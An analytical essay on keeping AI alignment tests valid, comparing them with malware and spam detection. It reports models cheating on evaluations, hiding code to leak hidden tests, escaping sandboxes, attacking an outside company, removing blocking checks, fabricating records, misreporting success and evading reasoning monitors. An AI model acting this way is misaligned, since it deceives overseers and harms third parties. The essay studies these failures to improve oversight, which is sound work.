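Aonzo and colleagues also advise testers to treat an agent's attempts to examine its environment as a warning sign and to limit what the agent can find out. Such a warning would produce false alarms, because agents must inspect files and settings to do ordinary work. Maffia and colleagues had the same problem with the four techniques that legitimate programs used.

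Finally, they recommend repeating adversarial audits at unpredictable times after a system is deployed. This is the closest equivalent to watching malware on customers' machines. However, an audit is still a test, and the agent may recognise it.

### Where the comparison weakens

Evasive malware is designed to hide, whereas an AI agent usually has a useful purpose and, as Aonzo and colleagues accept, may do harm only under certain conditions. An agent may also behave differently in tests because of its training, without any intent to deceive. For example, if training rewards cautious answers to prompts that look like tests, a model may learn to be more cautious with those prompts than with others.

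Malware authors deliberately write evasion into a program's code, so analysts can look for it, counter it and see whether the file then becomes active. In Maffia and colleagues' yearly samples, more than 98% of the malware that started became active under these countermeasures. Testers can similarly suppress a model's internal signal that it is being tested, but they have no comparable way to confirm that this worked. If the model still behaves well, either the test was not changing its behaviour or the suppression missed the relevant signal.

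Malware analysts can treat a harmless trace as suspicious when other evidence, such as later antivirus verdicts, shows that the file is malicious. Developers testing an AI model hope to see good behaviour, and they usually have no separate verdict to check it against. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes the related point that tests can show a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one.

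Later checks are also harder for agents than for malware. Kaya and colleagues labelled their test files with antivirus reports from four years later, and had traces from the computers those files had infected. A developer may have records of what an agent did in real use, but the harmful actions among them may look routine. Aonzo and colleagues give the examples of approving a transaction, changing a setting and suppressing an alert, each of which can be right or wrong depending on the circumstances. There may also be no one to dispute the action later, as a cardholder can dispute a fraudulent payment.

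## Keeping alignment tests valid as models improve

A spam filter's old test score becomes misleading because the mail changes while the filter stays the same. In alignment measurement, developers replace the model under test every few months, and the new model may react differently to an unchanged test. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

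### Four sources of drift

Each new model is a new population, much as next year's malware is a new population of files. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two successive models a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, peralice added a sentence at the start saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the sentence and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% without it and 7% with it. The sentence hardly affected the first model but cut its successor's cheating by about four fifths, though the experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative.

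Training can also reward a model for passing the test. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader sees evidence that testers rely on, the model may learn to make that evidence look good. Testers search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that graders in some of its recent training had accidentally read this reasoning, but presented evidence that the mistake had not made it less useful to testers. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with that analysis.

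Test items leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, with hidden tests that check each solution. One problem could be passed only by adding a parameter, `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not ask for. GPT-5.2 added it, and its reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

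New abilities bring failures that no existing test defines as failures. A model that works for hours can take a series of steps that are each allowed but together lead to an outcome nobody authorised. After incidents with such a model, OpenAI paused internal use of it and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, gives another example. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them too. A test of whether agents obey instructions might have counted this as a success.

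### One model with three time horizons

Scoring rules can also stop working. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

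| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves eight honestly, fails six and cheats on six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester drops those tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its 50% time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

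Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures skill at finding faults in the test. Leaving the attempts out avoids both errors, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The same problem arises with malware that does nothing in a sandbox. In all three figures, undetected cheating also counts as honest success.

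METR considered none of them a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of its rivals. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked. The evaluation was designed to measure whether the agents could hack, but the incident showed that they would attack an outside company. Partly because of incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its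 estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

### Versions and reruns

Alignment testers have adopted many of the practices used to keep tests of detectors valid. OpenAI runs fixed sets of tasks on each generation of models to catch regressions. The tests for GPT-6.2 cover, for example, whether agents get around explicit restrictions or hide obstacles that stopped them from finishing a task.

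Fixed tests need version records that cover the surrounding software as well as the tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the institute significantly upgraded the software that runs models on the benchmark in February 2026, and that it uses only 484 of the 500 problems. Scores from before and after the upgrade come from different versions of the test, even though they have the same name.

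Running old models on a new test solves part of this problem, because differences between their scores and those of newer models can't then come from a change of test. OpenAI did this with its tests of monitorability, which measure how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, for example from its written reasoning. It ran all the tests on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and o3, and some of them on the older o1, then added the results to the models' existing system cards. Scores can still differ because models react differently to the same test.

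Anthropic's test of sandbox escapes illustrates that limit. The company placed models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

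| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The last two models differ by about four scenarios, which could easily be chance. The fall from 21% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, but Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Two other findings allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall could be due to models recognizing the tests.

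In Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, reviewers with access to a model's internal activity judge whether awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reviewers judged that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If neither model ever escaped in those transcripts and nothing else changed, the escape rate would have fallen only from 21% to about 18%.

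In peralice's experiment, the sentence about a benchmark cut cheating from 34% to 7% in the model that underlies both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. If every sandbox scenario were as obviously a test, and the effect were equally strong, Mythos 5.2 would escape in about 15% of scenarios it did not recognise as tests. Most of the improvement would then be due to the model recognising the tests.

Both calculations give only bounds, because they apply numbers from one kind of test to another. The new model's true escape rate could be closer to 3% or to 15%. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often recognition occurs without estimating how much it changes behaviour. Rerunning the scenarios with the recognition signal suppressed, as in the earlier experiments, would narrow the range.

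### Private tests and outside testers

Keeping a test private prevents leaks but makes the test harder for others to check. OpenAI published the data and code for much of its monitorability suite and held back tests that rely on private or restricted data. To measure ability at work, OpenAI recommends tasks such as those in GDPval, which experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. Writing and grading such tasks takes far more labour than scraping problems from public projects.

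The most realistic private data are records of real use. According to OpenAI, outside testers generally can't get them because user conversations are private. In the TREC spam track, the owner of each private mailbox could run the filters because the owner was not competing. An AI developer owns both the private data and the model under test, so someone from outside has to take part in the testing.

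OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The results are not out yet. METR worked under tighter conditions in June, when OpenAI had to review and approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

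### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests programming ability, but its retirement is the best documented of any AI test, and alignment tests could fail for the same reasons. OpenAI published it in August 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

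OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of implementation that the problem did not specify, so they rejected many correct solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem never mentioned.
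- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500 (83.6%), and the best model was already within three points of that. A model that had seen the answers could score higher. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. The entire six-month improvement was 30 problems, so leaks on this scale could explain it, although there is no evidence that they did.

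To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the official solution or exact problem details for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so a second model checked whether it had done so in the strongest cases, and people then reviewed those cases.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model had failed, like vendors who dispute only the malware samples their products missed. This selection is likely to turn up tests that reject correct work, but it would miss most tests that accept wrong solutions. The 59.4% therefore can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

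Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed". It was retired 18 months after publication, and only after a human audit and a search for leaks. At the time, OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, in which the same search had found fewer and milder leaks. *How we measure alignment* states that developers must keep making alignment tests more realistic, but gives no date or threshold for dropping one. The WildList did have a one-year limit, though the rest of its removal process worked poorly.

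### New scenarios from real work

Developers can also update a test based on what models have done in deployment. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new adversarial tests, and reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour after deployment. This is encouraging because few alignment tests are checked against real-world behaviour, but OpenAI judged the result of its own improvements.

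Another method takes real conversations, with users' identities removed, and has different models continue them from the same point. This makes the comparison fairer than one between models that served different users. For agents, a separate language model simulates tool responses, using a snapshot of the files and the recorded session. If those responses contradict one another, an agent may notice that the environment is artificial. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial, so the simulation has to improve as the models do.

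A third source is auditor agents, which have a large computing budget to search for misbehaviour and change their approach after each attempt. They found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI validates such findings and turns them into fixed tests. Auditor agents play the same role in alignment testing as adaptive attacks do in malware detection. Their success rate shows what a model can be led to do, but it is weak evidence of how often the model does so in ordinary work.

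Developers tend to train models on the failures they have turned into tests. A good score then shows that they fixed the known case. To learn whether the fix extends further, they need variants of the scenario kept out of training.

### People checking the graders

Automated graders make mistakes in both directions, and reading transcripts can reveal which. In the SWE-bench audit, the engineers found that tests had rejected correct work. On a honeypot benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. Some of the runs marked as cheating looked like false alarms because the model's description of its solution seemed innocent. Closer reading showed that the description was false. It gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

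A reviewer who had checked only the model's explanations would have overruled a correct grader. Reviewers have to compare the explanations with the model's actions, which is slow for tasks that take hours. Checking a sample of runs helps, but the sample has to include some that the grader passed, because the grader's recall can't be estimated from flagged runs alone.

### Keeping a signal out of training

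Spammers dropped words that filters had learned to treat as evidence of spam. Training can unintentionally have a similar effect on a model. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 100 of 1,000 runs and mentions the violation in its reasoning in 80 of those 100. If a grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions a violation, training might reduce the violations or only the mentions. Either way, the number of visible violations could fall from 80 to eight. The true number would be about ten if the model broke the rule less often and still mentioned 80% of its violations, but it would remain 100 if only the mentions had become rarer.

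One safeguard is to let the monitor read the reasoning but hide it from the graders that determine training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, includes this rule in its proposed guidelines for safer training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. The guidelines also advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits at which training must stop. The accidental exposure of reasoning to graders shows that a company can adopt such a rule and still break it, so it also needs to check its training records.

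The results so far are mixed. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make reasoning much less informative, and that models which reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. But the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The blogger thezvi quotes this result in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and expects such monitoring to stop being useful where it matters most. Evading a monitor when a test asks for it is different from doing so unprompted. Still, the result means that hiding the reasoning from graders may not keep it informative, because a more capable model may control what it writes for other reasons.

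### Checking a test against real use

The malware researchers could tell how misleading the sandbox was by comparing its results with those from customers' machines. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison for six OpenAI models. It reports how often each model respected warnings in a safety test and how often it did so in comparable situations from records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

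All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. Their behaviour depended mainly on what they thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because a warning then looked like a planted instruction that they should ignore.

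That could be only a correlation, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This seems to conflict with peralice's result, where one sentence about a benchmark cut cheating sharply. But that sentence also described the benchmark as measuring agent behaviour, which hints at the purpose, and the two experiments used models from different companies.

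The study matched test cases to real sessions approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Its results still contradict the assumption that a model always looks better than it is when it recognizes a test.

### How the settings compare

Testers can compare a test with real use more easily if they know how often the misbehaviour occurs in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. Severe cases of evading a monitor and of misrepresenting success each occurred in about 2% of sessions. Some agents also claimed approval they had never received. These rates are among the few published for misaligned behaviour in real use, and they cover only coding.

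| Setting | Who adapts | How fast | Where labels come from | Base rate | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Spammers | Many techniques fade within a few years, others persist | Recipients, spam traps | Measurable, but 32% to 90% in one mailbox within a month | Annoyance, or a successful phishing email |
| Card fraud | Criminals | Poorly measured | Investigators within a day, cardholders within weeks | About 0.2% of payments in one dataset | The payment, which someone can refund |
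| Malware | Malware authors | Detectors can decay badly within two years | Antivirus engines, analysts | Estimates for Android run from 6% to 18.8% | An infected computer, stolen or encrypted files |
| Jailbreaks | People who write and share prompts | Experts may need hours, and shared prompts change over months | People or models that grade answers | About 0.27% of requests in one dataset, probably too low | Dangerous help for one user, or for many if the prompt spreads |
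| Model alignment | The developer through training, and possibly the model | With each new model, sometimes within ten weeks | Graders, reviewed transcripts, reported incidents | Mostly unknown; Zhang found about 2% for each of two behaviours | From a false report to an attack on another company |

In alignment, the developer who wants a valid test also trains the system being tested. Antivirus vendors have a similar conflict of interest when they supply test samples, but they don't write the malware. The harm from a missed fault also varies more in alignment than in spam, fraud or malware detection, so the base rate of common faults is a poor guide to the rare, most harmful ones. If testers found no attempt to escape control in 8,600 sessions, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one in 2,900 sessions.

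### Whether scores can stay comparable across generations

OpenAI's evidence gives some support to the view that fixed tests can still rank models. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use, even though the test understated how often every model misbehaved. Fixed tests also continue to detect deterioration. GPT-6.2's models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, and that increase is hard to attribute to models recognizing the tests.

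The thermometer comparison holds only if the bias is about the same for every model, but the gaps in that study varied by 27 points. Two models that both scored 50% on the test could succeed 60% and 87% of the time in use. If the gap changed by a similar amount between generations, a correction worked out for one would be wrong for the next.

The objection from thezvi is that tests become more misleading with each generation of models while the stakes rise, so developers whose scores stay level are losing ground. Similarly, METR might become more worried if later models showed much less open misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, since they could have learned to evade detection. It found some reassurance in Sol's open misbehaviour because this showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour.

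Taken alone, this reasoning would make every result alarming, because bad scores show misbehaviour and good ones might show concealment. It also assumes that models look better when they recognise a test, whereas in Hsu and Arnesen's study they looked worse. The objection can be tested with evidence other than the test score. Concealment becomes less likely if a model's internal activity, transcripts from real work and incident record all improve along with its score, and more likely if only the score improves. Peralice's results for Fable 5.2 look more like the second case, since the model avoided obvious honeypots but still cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw.

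Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between model behaviour in tests and in use. If it publishes the gap for each model, readers could correct the scores for common behaviours such as ignoring warnings. For rare and deliberate sabotage, there may be no real cases to compare with. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI avoids a single score for this or a similar reason. It will judge four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
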